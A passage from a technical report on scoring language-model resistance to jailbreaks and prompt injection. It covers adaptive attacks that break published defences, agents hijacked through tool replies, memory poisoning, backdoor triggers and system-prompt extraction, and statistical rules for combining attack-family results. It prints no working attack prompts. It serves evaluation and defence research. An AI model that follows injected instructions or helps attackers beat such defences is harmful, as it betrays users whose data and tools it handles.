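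Even with that label, a reader needs to know what counts as resistance. In each of their 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make an AI agent call a tool unrelated to the user's task. A program counts the attack as successful only if the agent calls that tool with nearly every detail correct. In one example, the attacker wants the agent to record three health readings. An agent that records two correctly and gets the third wrong has clearly followed the injected instruction, but the program counts the attack as failed.

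### Why the score is an upper bound

A tester can try only some of the attacks that exist. Maloyan proves that, under certain conditions, 1 − ASR converges to a value at least as high as the model's real robustness.

The proof concerns models that make a definite decision, such as choosing which of two answers is better. Maloyan defines decision robustness, written R_class, as the share of inputs for which no small change to the input would alter the decision. V is the probability that a random attack from the tested collection, applied to a random input, produces an output the attacker wants. The theorem is

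V ≤ 1 − R_class

and it rests on two main assumptions:

- Without an attack, the model never produces the bad output.
- Every attack stays close to the original input, for example by changing only a few characters.

By the first assumption, the decision was acceptable before the attack, so a successful attack must have changed it. By the second assumption, the attacked text is a close neighbour of the original. Every successful attack therefore shows that a small change to the input alters the decision, which means the input was not robust. So the share of successes can't be larger than the share of inputs that aren't robust.

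If the tester draws inputs and attacks independently at random, the measured ASR approaches V as the test grows. The indicator 1 − ASR therefore approaches 1 − V, which is at least R_class. In a small test, the indicator can still fall below R_class by chance.

For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 texts have at least one close variant that changes the model's decision. The decision robustness is 70%. A tester tries one attack on each text and 120 succeed, so the score is 88. For the other 180 vulnerable texts, either the attack missed a change that would have worked, or the decision would have changed in a way that didn't help the attacker.

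These assumptions rule out most of the attacks in this report. Jailbreaks and prompt injections often add whole paragraphs, and Maloyan says the strict bound doesn't cover them. Maloyan instead offers a curve fitted to data and describes it as a hypothesis. The assumption about clean inputs often fails too, since models sometimes answer harmful requests that come without any attack. If the model produces a bad output on a share β of clean inputs, the indicator can settle as much as β below R_class.

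A simpler inequality in the thesis is more useful for jailbreaks and injections, because it doesn't require attacks to stay close to the original text. The inequality is that an attacker who can pick the best available attack for each goal succeeds at least as often as a fixed mix of attacks, as long as the attacks in the mix are among those available. The score on a fixed mix is therefore an upper bound on resistance to that attacker, apart from chance and the judge's mistakes.

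With a reliable judge, a low score is therefore good evidence that a target is weak, but a high score could mean either that the target is strong or that the attacks were weak. This ambiguity can remain even when testers try to adapt their attacks. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence for AI agents, reports an attempt to use a published tool that improves injections by trial and error. Against most combinations of model and defence, the tool never had a successful injection to learn from. The resulting score would have been high, but the researchers say that a failed search is not evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks, and they claim robustness only to fixed ones.

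### Twelve defences that looked nearly perfect

A resistance score can overstate a defence's real resistance by almost the full 100 points. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported ASRs near zero, using fixed attacks or automated attacks not designed for the defence. When Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, the ASR rose above 90% for most of the defences.

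Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which use instructions to keep a model focused on the user's task, had ASRs as low as 1% against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on example attacks, had a reported ASR of 2%. All three would have scored 98 or 99. The table shows how they and some of the other defences performed under adaptive attack, with scores calculated from the ASRs.

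| Defence | How it works | Adaptive ASR | Resistance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra instructions | above 95% | below 5 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% | 4 |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% | 0 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | above 90% | below 10 |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% | 29 |
| MELON, attacker unaware of the defence | Second run as a check | 76% | 24 |
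| MELON, attacker who knows the defence | Second run as a check | 95% | 5 |

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, fixed attacks succeeded in none, an automated adaptive attack in 69%, and the participants collectively in all. The corresponding resistance scores are 100, 31 and 0.

The adaptive scores don't rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and picked whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each one. PIGuard's 29 therefore isn't evidence that it is better than MetaSecAlign. They also gave the attackers generous computing resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Some of the attackers could see the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not. But they checked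 the successes by hand, so a faulty judge is unlikely to explain the results. They conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a smaller study, found the same pattern with less extreme figures. On a small Qwen model, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all had low ASRs against fixed attacks, but up to 50% against adaptive ones. The comparison exaggerates the effect of adapting the attacks, because it used 420 cases for the fixed attacks and a "vulnerable subset" of 40 for the adaptive ones. Even so, MetaSecAlign's implied score of at least 50 is far above the 4 implied by Nasr and colleagues' results. The two studies used different models and cases, but also different attackers, and a score from an adaptive test still depends on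 the attacker.

This makes it hard to compare two defences, since one may have faced a more persistent attacker. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) addresses the problem for different ways of writing a prompt by running the same automated attackers against every version, then testing the best attacks on new questions. The researchers call the method imperfect because an automated attacker may happen to be better against one version than another.

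### The same tasks with fixed and adapted injections

The cleanest comparison uses the same tasks and targets for both kinds of attack. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks, using prompt injections collected mostly from real websites. They first tried each injection unchanged. If it failed, an automated attacker revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in total. The counts and scores below are calculated from the published rates.

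| Target | Tasks lost to fixed injections | Score, fixed | Score, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 99.5 | 34.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 99.4 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 6 | 99.4 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 98.0 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 97.1 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 97.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 41 | 96.0 | 6.5 |

All seven models score between 96 and 99.5 on the fixed injections. On the adapted ones, scores range from 4.6 to 69.3 and the ranking changes. Sonnet 5 moves from fourth to first, by a wide margin. Kimi K2, which is one task behind GPT-5.5 on the fixed injections, is last on the adapted ones.

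Part of the fall comes from the number of attempts, because the fixed injections got one and the adapted ones up to 64. Chen and colleagues don't report results for 64 attempts with the fixed injections, but the formula for repeated attempts gives a rough ceiling. If each attempt on Kimi K2 had the same 0.59% chance as the first, 64 attempts would succeed on about 32% of the tasks, and on fewer if some tasks were harder than others. The measured figure is 95%, so most of the fall must come from adapting the injections. For Sonnet 5, which started at 2.05%, the ceiling is about 73% and the measured figure is only 31%, so repetition alone could explain the result.

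Success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 41% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to influence its answer, but in 8% of those where the attacker wanted it to change something, such as a file or a message. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. Attacks on the five other models succeeded in at least 59% of tasks of either kind.

### Gemini 4 Argon as target and attacker

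A test can also use fixed attacks that people adapted to other models. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models have an ASR below 1% on injections from Gray Swan's public arena. Participants wrote those injections against earlier models, and testers now replay them on new ones. These results would give the newer models scores above 99.

To test whether that meant the problem was solved, Kurakin and colleagues had AI agents search for new injections, running the agents on different models. The table gives ARR@150, the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted the first 150 attempts. The last column gives the same measure for the full run of up to 320 attempts.

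| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | Argon, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

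Gemini 4 Argon is the most resistant target and also the most effective attacker. It had a perfect score against each of the three weaker attackers. A perfect score on 100 scenarios puts an upper limit of about 3% on the true ASR, but only for those attackers. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of the scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within the full budget.

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that resistance falls as attackers become more capable. Their evidence is mostly the drop between 3.8 Flash and Argon. Average resistance over the seven targets is 42.1% against both Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, 38.7% against 3.8 Flash and 23.1% against Argon. With 100 scenarios, small differences between cells are weak evidence, and two of the paper's tables give 11% and 17% for what appears to be the same pairing. Larger falls, such as from 73% to 34% or from 100% to 87%, are stronger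 evidence.

The attacker's access and experience also changed the scores, even though the target and the limit of 150 attempts stayed the same in each comparison. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Argon, Argon's score fell from 100 to 92 if the attacker could read Argon's reasoning. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini's score fell from 34 to 5 if the attacker could use what it had learned from earlier scenarios.

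The two tests differ in more than the attacker, so the results don't show that the true score of the newer Gemini models has dropped from 99 to 66. Google DeepMind switched off the safety classifiers and other defences that normally surround its models. The tool calls in its scenarios are also mostly harmless, so a model can't protect itself by recognising that an action is dangerous. The researchers deliberately chose such calls to measure whether a model ignores instructions that don't come from its user, and they point out that someone could chain harmless steps into a harmful action. But a model that follows an attacker's instruction to record a health reading might still refuse to send a user's files to a stranger.

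Another of their experiments suggests how much such conditions can matter. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 10.6% of attacks in the main test. When they attacked the same model through Google's commercial service, with its usual defences on, they succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, for a score of 92.5. That test used different goals and allowed only 25 attempts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the defences.

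### What a fixed set of attacks is good for

One clear advantage of fixed attacks is that other people can repeat the test. Maple and colleagues argue that people who base deployment or regulatory decisions on a benchmark need results they can reproduce and defend. They present version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark as a complete, fixed procedure that researchers can compare later evaluations with. But Kurakin and colleagues say that almost nobody can rerun the published adaptive attacks on a new model, because most researchers withhold their code or attacker models for fear of misuse. The one open-source attacker they could reproduce succeeded in only 2 of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

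A repeatable test is good for detecting changes. A developer can rerun old attacks after every update, and if one that used to fail now succeeds, the update has probably reopened a weakness. Repeating the test also helps isolate the effect of a defence. For the JailbreakBench leaderboard, Chao and colleagues take attacks on an undefended model and replay them against the same model with a defence added. A lower ASR then means that the defence stops some of those attacks, but it doesn't measure how well the defence would resist attacks designed to beat it.

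The goals and the judge have to stay fixed, as well as the attacks. Chao and colleagues found a slightly lower ASR for GCG, the automated suffix attack, than earlier papers had reported. They attribute this mainly to harder goals and a stricter judge.

Repeating the same attacks becomes less useful over time. Developers can train on them, deliberately or not, which can raise a model's score without making it more resistant to new attacks. Kurakin and colleagues say the fixed attacks in the early injection benchmarks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. Once every model scores 99 or 100, the test can still detect a model that gets worse, but it can't show which of the others is more resistant.

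An adaptive test can be partly repeatable if the tester keeps the attacker's model, budget and starting material the same. When the attacker changes, the tester has to test the older targets again. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes such a programme, in which a suite of adaptive attacks runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

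The table of attackers and targets shows why the older versions need to be included. If Google DeepMind had tested each Gemini model only against an attacker of its own generation, the scores would have been 17, 82, 73 and 87, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would have looked less resistant than 3.7 Flash. Against Argon, the scores are 3, 31, 34 and 87, rising with each version.

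## Combining different attack families into one figure

Testers usually try several attack families on a model, such as role-play, encoding and multi-turn persuasion, and measure an ASR for each. To report a single score out of 100, they have to combine those rates. They often use the plain average, which can give the same score to two models with very different weaknesses.

### Two models that both score 80

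Suppose a tester tries four attack families on the same 100 goals, with one attempt per goal in each family:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Family 4 | Mean ASR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 2% | 2% | 74% | 20% | 80 |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80 |

An attacker who picks a family at random and gets one try has a 20% chance of success against either model. But an attacker who knows that the fourth family works on Model A can use it every time and achieve 74% of the goals. On Model B, every family works equally well, so knowing which one to use gives the attacker no advantage.

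The worst-family ASR, the highest rate among the families tested, shows this difference. It is 74% for A and 20% for B, so their scores are 26 and 80.

Real models can have a profile like A's. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models. The ASR for Phi-4-14B was 32% or lower in every family except obfuscation, which hides the request in a cipher, unusual characters or a foreign language. A tester who left obfuscation out would have missed this model's main weakness. Obfuscation had some success on all seven models, while plain requests had none on four of them.

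Chance can make the worst family look worse than it is, as with the worst harm category in a table. If B's true rate is 20% in all four families and chance affects each one separately, the highest measured rate will average about 24% with 100 goals per family and about 33% with ten. The highest measured rate also tends to rise as the tester adds families.

### Which goals each family reaches

The union ASR is the share of goals that at least one of the tested families reaches. It describes an attacker who tries every family on every goal. It can't be lower than the highest family rate, and it can't be higher than all the rates added together:

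highest ASR ≤ union ASR ≤ sum of the ASRs (or 100%, if the sum is larger)

For Model A, the fourth family reaches 74 goals and the other three reach two each, adding at most six more, so the union ASR is between 74% and 80%. For Model B, the four families might all reach the same 20 goals or reach 80 different ones between them, so the union ASR could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and B could even be the weaker model by this measure.

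If success in one family says nothing about success in another, the union is

union ASR = 1 − (1 − ASR₁) × (1 − ASR₂) × (1 − ASR₃) × (1 − ASR₄)

which gives 1 − 0.98³ × 0.26, or 75.5%, for A and 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59.0%, for B. The scores under each rule are:

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80 |
| Worst family | 26 | 80 |
| Union, if the families are independent | 24.5 | 41.0 |
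| Union, possible range | 20 to 26 | 20 to 80 |

Independence between attack families is an assumption that the tester cannot confirm from the families' success rates alone. To find how many goals at least one family reached, the tester needs a record of which goals each family reached.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two measures for a related problem, where one attack has several variants. The first is the union, which the paper calls Union Coverage. The second is the gap between the best and mean rates, divided by the best rate. Applied to the four families, the second measure is 0.73 for A and 0 for B. The paper treats 0 as a sign that the published rate is representative. The rate is representative of each variant separately, but in a case like B, an attacker who tries all of them may still reach up to four times as many goals.

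*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) includes the counts needed to calculate a real union. The researchers attacked several safeguards with two families, a genetic search and an attack driven by a language model. They ran each family three times over 100 harmful behaviours, for 300 cases per safeguard. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates and counts.

| Safeguard | Genetic | Model-driven | Mean | Union | Union if independent |
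|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 3% | 19% | 11% | 21.3% | 21.7% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 41% | 75.7% | 76.8% |

The guard is much stronger than the refusal-priming prompt against the genetic search but weaker against the model-driven attack. Against the guard, only the model-driven attack succeeded on 55 cases, only the genetic search on six, and both on three. For both safeguards, assuming that the two attacks succeed independently gives a close estimate of how many cases at least one of them succeeds on.

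These figures don't compare the two families fairly, because the genetic search evaluated a median of 720 candidates per behaviour and the model-driven attack only 24. According to the paper, its measure of agreement between the families is also bound to be low when one succeeds far more often than the other.

With more families, the mean can fall much further below the union. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of encoded jailbreaks against models that read images, the union ASR was 3.3 times the mean without a defence and up to 6.8 times the mean with one. A defence that stops most attacks greatly lowers the mean, but the attacker needs only one that still works. The union also included behaviours that the strongest attack missed. With only a guard in place, the best single attack reached 53% to 73% of the behaviours in the union.

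Any union of attack families reaches more goals partly because it includes more attempts. Suppose every attempt on Model B has a 20% chance of success on every goal, whichever family the attacker uses. Four attempts with the same family would then reach 59.0% of the goals, as many as one attempt with each of the four. To show that the families complement each other, a tester has to compare their union with the same number of attempts using the strongest family alone. The judge's false positives also accumulate across families, as they do over repeated attempts.

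### What the weights can do

As with harm categories, a tester can give the families different weights, as long as they add up to 1. The choice makes a large difference to Model A:

| Weight of family 4 | Weight of each other family | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 80 | 80 |
| 70% | 10% | 47.6 | 80 |
| 10% | 30% | 90.8 | 80 |

B's score never changes, because its rate is the same for every family. A's score changes by 43 points between the last two rows, although the model and the test results are the same. A scores better than B whenever the fourth family has less than a quarter of the weight.

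Adding families also changes the weights. Suppose the tester adds six families that A resists completely. The ten rates still add up to 80%, so the mean ASR falls from 20% to 8% and the score rises from 80 to 92. A's worst-family score stays at 26, and its union ASR doesn't change because no attack in the new families succeeds. If B also resists the six new families completely, its score rises to 92 too, so the two still tie when tested on the same suite. But comparing A's score on ten families with B's score on four would make A look more resistant than B.

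Splitting a family has the opposite effect. If the tester counts three near-identical versions of the fourth attack as separate families, A's six rates are 2%, 2%, 2%, 74%, 74% and 74%. Their mean is 38%, for a score of 62. This can happen unintentionally, because a tester who collects published attacks will find many versions of some and few of others. Nguyen and colleagues list the averaging rule among the details others need to check a result. They are referring to averaging across requests and categories, but the rule for averaging across attack families is needed just as much.

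Weak attacks can pull the average success rate below the rate for plain questions with no attack. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks*, tried ten attacks on 13 models with 1,525 harmful questions. On a version of GPT-4, plain questions succeeded 16.26% of the time, but the paper's average over the attacks was 9.14%. (The ten printed rates have a mean of 11.3%, so the researchers may have weighted them.) Two of the attacks never succeeded, while the best, ReNeLLM, succeeded 24.91% of the time.

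An average ASR below the plain-question rate may be a sign of some resistance to jailbreaks, as Chen and colleagues read it, but an attacker whose disguise fails can still ask the plain question. If a tester counted plain questions as a separate family, GPT-4's worst-family ASR would be 24.91% and its union ASR at least that high. The 9.14% average would predict the success rate only of an attacker who kept using attacks that don't work.

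### GPT-4o and Gemma2-27B

An agent benchmark from 2024 shows the same problem with real models, although all of them are now old. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, tested 13 models as agents in ten settings, such as finance and online shopping. An attack succeeded if the agent used the tools that the attacker wanted it to use. The benchmark has five families, which differ mainly in where the attacker's text gets in:

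| Family | Where the text gets in | GPT-4o | Gemma2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user's prompt | 60.35% | 96.75% |
| Indirect prompt injection | A tool's reply | 62.45% | 14.20% |
| Memory poisoning | Stored plans that the agent looks up | 10.00% | 6.25% |
| Mixed attack | All three of the above | 89.25% | 100.00% |
| Plan-of-Thought backdoor | The system prompt, with a trigger in the user's prompt | 100.00% | 54.50% |
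| Mean | | 64.41% | 54.34% |

Direct injection succeeds almost every time on Gemma2-27B, an open-weight model from Google, but only about 60% of the time on GPT-4o. Gemma still looks safer when the mean rates are converted to scores, with 45.7 against 35.6 for GPT-4o.

The other rules don't distinguish between the two models. Each model has one attack family with a success rate of 100%, so both have a worst-family score of 0. If the tester tries all the families on the same tasks, both also have a union score of 0.

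The mean also depends on which attack families the benchmark includes and how it weights them. The mixed attack combines three of the other families, so those weaknesses count twice. Without the mixed attack, the means are 58.2% for GPT-4o and 42.9% for Gemma, and the gap grows to 15 points. Leaving out the backdoor instead brings the models almost level, at 55.5% and 54.3%. A company that writes its own system prompt and lets nobody else change it would have good reason to leave the backdoor out. If direct injection made up more than about 37% of the attacks and the other four families shared the rest equally, Gemma would have the higher ASR.

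### Three figures from Raccoon

Some benchmarks report more than one combined figure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Raccoon*, tested whether attackers could get a chatbot application to reveal the instructions its developer had written for it. They used the instructions of 197 real applications and 42 attacks, with three attacks in each of 14 families. They combined the results in three ways:

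- The maximum is the ASR of the single most successful attack.
- The average takes the best attack in each family and averages those rates.
- The share of working families is the proportion in which the best attack succeeds on more than half of the applications.

If each of the four invented families contains one attack, Model A's figures are 74%, 20% and 25%, and Model B's are 20%, 20% and 0%. Only the average, 20% for both, doesn't distinguish them. But the share of working families depends on a 50% cutoff, so it is 0% for a model with an ASR of 49% in every family and 100% for a model with 51% in every family.

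The results for four of the seven models, without any instruction to keep the text secret, were:

| Model | Maximum | Average | Working families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 95% | 70% | 87% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 94% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5-1106 | 84% | 32% | 7% |

GPT-4-1106 is the most vulnerable model by the maximum, and Llama-2-70b-chat by the other two figures. For someone protecting one valuable set of instructions, the maximum is more relevant, because a thief needs only one attack that works. The average and the share are more useful to a developer who wants to know how many kinds of attack need fixing. (The shares are all multiples of one-fifteenth, not one-fourteenth, so the researchers seem to have used a different number of families in this calculation.)

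The maximum ASR can understate the share of applications that at least one attack breaks, since an application that resists the most successful attack might fail against another. Like any other ASR, it also depends on the safeguards. When Wang and colleagues added instructions not to reveal the text, GPT-4-1106's maximum fell from 99% to an average of 3% across 14 such instructions, and it became the most resistant of the seven models.

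### The mean and its standard deviation

*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the mean ASR over many attacks together with the standard deviation, which measures how far the individual rates lie from that mean. Model A's standard deviation is 31 points and Model B's is 0, so a reader given both figures can see that A's rates are uneven.

The mean attack success rate doesn't show how successful the worst attack was. In the TeleAI-Safety results for 15 attacks, OpenAI's o1 has a lower mean than GPT-5 (21% against 28%) and a similar standard deviation (20 points against 18), but the most successful attack reached 73% on o1 and 61% on GPT-5. If the resistance score is 100 minus the success rate, o1 ranks above GPT-5 on the mean (79 against 72) but below it on the worst attack (27 against 39).

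That reversal depends on a single attack, Morpheus, which the researchers developed themselves and which adapts its approach over several turns. Without Morpheus, o1's worst rate would fall from 73% to 52%, while GPT-5's would stay at 61%. A new attack can therefore change a worst-attack score substantially. This is reasonable for a defender, because a new attack also changes how secure the model really is.

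A small standard deviation doesn't mean a model is safe, either. DeepSeek-R1 has the smallest of the 14 models, at 8 points, because every attack worked on it fairly well. Its mean ASR is 50%, and the least successful attack reached 38%.

The means for commercial and open-weight models aren't quite comparable, because the open-weight models faced four extra attacks. Qwen2.5-7B has a mean of 39% over its 19 attacks, just above GPT-4.1 mini's 38% over 15. Over the 15 attacks that both models faced, Qwen's mean is 37%, just below GPT-4.1 mini's. The difference is too small to matter much, but the order of the two models depends on which attacks are included.

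### What image-classifier researchers do

Researchers who study image classifiers faced this problem earlier. They usually report accuracy under attack, the share of images that the model still labels correctly, so higher is better. Attacks differ in how they change an image. An ℓ∞ attack may change every pixel slightly, while an ℓ₁ attack limits the total change and can concentrate it on a few pixels. An ℓ₂ attack falls between the two.

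Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two error rates for such cases. The first is the average of the error rates for each attack type. The second is the error rate against an attacker who picks the most effective type for each image, which corresponds to the union ASR. They consider the average useful for seeing how resistance to one type trades off against resistance to another, but not the most appropriate measure for security. In a simple statistical model, they prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for some pairs of attack types, because resisting one means relying on features that the other can alter. Training against one type can therefore make a model more vulnerable to another.

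Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, also count an image as correct only if no attack in the test changes its label. Their results for four handwritten-digit classifiers show why this matters. The means are calculated from their figures.

| Classifier | ℓ∞ | ℓ₂ | ℓ₁ | Mean accuracy | Accuracy against all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
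| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% | 55.3% | 8% |
| AVG | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% | 34.9% |
| MAX | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| MSD | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 58.4% |

ABS, AVG and MAX have almost the same mean, but their accuracy against all attacks ranges from 8% to 42.1%. Like Model A, ABS has one very weak point. The comparison with the other classifiers isn't exact, because the ABS figures come from an earlier paper that used somewhat different limits on the attacks, and the 8% is an upper bound.

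The remaining names refer to training methods. AVG trains on images altered by every type of attack, and MAX trains on the most damaging type for each image. MSD, Maini and colleagues' own method, considers all three types at each step of the search for a damaging change. On a second set of images, AVG did better than MAX against all attacks (40.6% versus 34.9%), so neither older method is consistently better.

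The image research also shows that assuming independence is risky. One of Tramèr and Boneh's classifiers had an average accuracy of 64.1% over two types of attack and 61.1% against their union. If the two types had succeeded independently, accuracy against the union would have been at most 41%. For most images, the classifier was either correct under both types or wrong under both, unlike in the safeguard study, where independence was a good guess.

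An attacker who blends attack families can succeed on more inputs than the union of the separate attacks. Tramèr and Boneh combined an ℓ∞ attack with a rotation and shift of the image, weakening each so that the total stayed within a fixed budget. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% against the union of the two separate attacks to 62.6% against the blend. On small colour photographs, it fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Blending ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ attacks had much less effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

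Combining language attacks can be effective too. In *Raccoon*, when the application had instructions to protect its text, the best single attack on GPT-3.5-1106 succeeded 26% of the time and the best compound attack succeeded 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't report how often at least one of the single attacks succeeded, so the compound attack may have worked only in cases where some single attack also did.

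*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) brings the different rules into one framework, with three ways to judge a classifier that faces several types of attack. If the defender knows how often attackers use each type, the expected error is the average of the errors weighted by those frequencies. If not, the defender can use the highest error for any type. The defender can also keep the whole list of errors and set a separate limit for each one. With a limit of 25% for every family, Model B would pass and Model A would fail on the fourth.

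They also adjust for how hard each attack is to resist. Their competitiveness ratio divides a classifier's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy that any model can achieve under it, then multiplies by 100. Since nobody knows the true best, they estimate it by training models against that attack. For the invented example, suppose A and B are the only models, so the best available resistance is 98% in the first three families and 80% in the fourth:

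| | Families 1 to 3 | Family 4 | Average ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 32.5 | 83.1 | 32.5 |
| Model B | 81.6 | 100 | 86.2 | 81.6 |

The average ratio puts B slightly ahead, because a point of resistance counts for more in a family where the best model resists less. This is fair if the fourth family really is harder to resist. But a new model that resisted that family better than the current best would lower the ratios of both A and B without changing how often attacks on them succeed.

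Dai and colleagues evaluated 16 classifiers on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. They found that existing defences had improved average robustness, but every classifier did worse than random guessing against its worst attack, a failure that the average alone would not show.

### When an average is the right answer

An average over attack families, like one over harm categories, is a good measure when its weights match a known mix of attacks. Suppose 5% of the recorded attacks on a company's service use the fourth family and the rest are spread evenly over the other three. A's weighted ASR is then 0.05 × 74% + 0.95 × 2%, or 5.6%, while B's is 20%. Over 10,000 attempts, the company can expect 560 successful attacks on A and 2,000 on B. A is the better choice, even though its worst-family score is 54 points lower.

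The mean is also less sensitive to chance than the worst-family ASR. If the results in the four families are independent, B's measured mean has a standard error of two points, compared with four for each family rate. The mean also avoids the upward bias that comes from picking the highest measured rate.

The records only help while attackers keep behaving the same way, though. They also leave out attacks the company failed to notice, which may well be the successful ones. If someone posts a working attack from the fourth family online, that family's share could rise quickly, and A loses its advantage once it passes 25%. If every attacker switches to that family, A's ASR is 74%. The average is therefore more suitable for routine, untargeted attacks than for an attacker who studies one system and chooses its weakest point.

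If one model's ASR is no higher than another's in every attack family, it can't rank worse on a weighted mean or on worst-family ASR. The same is true of any rule that uses only the family rates and never treats a higher rate as an improvement. In Agent Security Bench, Llama 3 8B has a lower ASR than both GPT-4o and Gemma2-27B in all five families, so no such rule ranks it below either of them. However, it also completed only 1.5% of its ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out many of the attacks. Only 21 of the benchmark's 78 pairs of models have such a clear order. In the other 57, either model can come out ahead, depending on the weights.

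The union ASR can break this pattern, because the family rates don't determine it. Suppose a new model has an ASR of 19% in each of the four families, one point lower than B's. If each family succeeds on different goals against the new model, its union ASR is 76%, while if all four succeed on the same 20 goals against B, B's union ASR is only 20%. The new model is sure to have the lower union ASR only if every goal that attacks achieve against it is also achieved against B.

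Averaging is hardest to defend when it combines jailbreaks, which mostly harm other people, with indirect prompt injections, which mostly harm the user. Suppose Model C has an ASR of 40% for jailbreaks and 2% for injections, and Model D has the reverse. Both have a mean ASR of 21% and a score of 79.

Very few buyers should be indifferent between C and D. A public chatbot that reads only what its users type isn't exposed to indirect injections, so its operator should choose D. A firm whose employees use an assistant to read email from outside faces more risk from injections and should probably choose C. The operator of a service with both kinds of risk needs both rates. A plain average gives a point of risk to users the same weight as a point of risk to everyone else, and counting successful attacks can't justify that weighting.

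## What counting successes leaves out: severity, cost and usefulness

All the ways of combining attack families start from a yes-or-no verdict on each response. Many judges give a score between 0 and 1, and the tester counts each response above a chosen threshold as a success. The count leaves out how harmful each success was, what resources the attacker used, and whether the target is still useful to honest users.

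### Three sets of marks

An appendix to *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* illustrates the problem using hypothetical scores. An attacker gets four responses per goal, a judge scores each one for harm, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.

| Marks for the four responses | ASR within four attempts | EVUS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 | 0% | 0.49 |
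| 0.51, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.319 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 |

The best responses in the first two rows differ by only 0.02, but the ASR goes from 0% to 100%. The last two rows have the same ASR, although one attacker got a single borderline answer and the other got a very harmful answer every time. The ASR also doesn't show that the attacker in the last row needs one attempt, while the attacker in the second row may need all four.

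The last column is the paper's alternative, Expected Volume Under the Surface (EVUS). It starts from the expected success rate for n responses drawn from a pool of m, then averages that rate over every n from 1 to m and every threshold τ from 0 to 1:

EVUS for one goal = (1 ÷ m) × Σₙ ∫ (expected success rate for n responses at threshold τ) dτ

Averaging over all thresholds gives the expected mark of the best of the n responses. In the second row, one draw has a one-in-four chance of finding the 0.51, so the expected best mark is 0.1275. For two, three and four draws it is 0.255, 0.3825 and 0.51, and the average of the four figures is 0.319. The tester then averages over goals.

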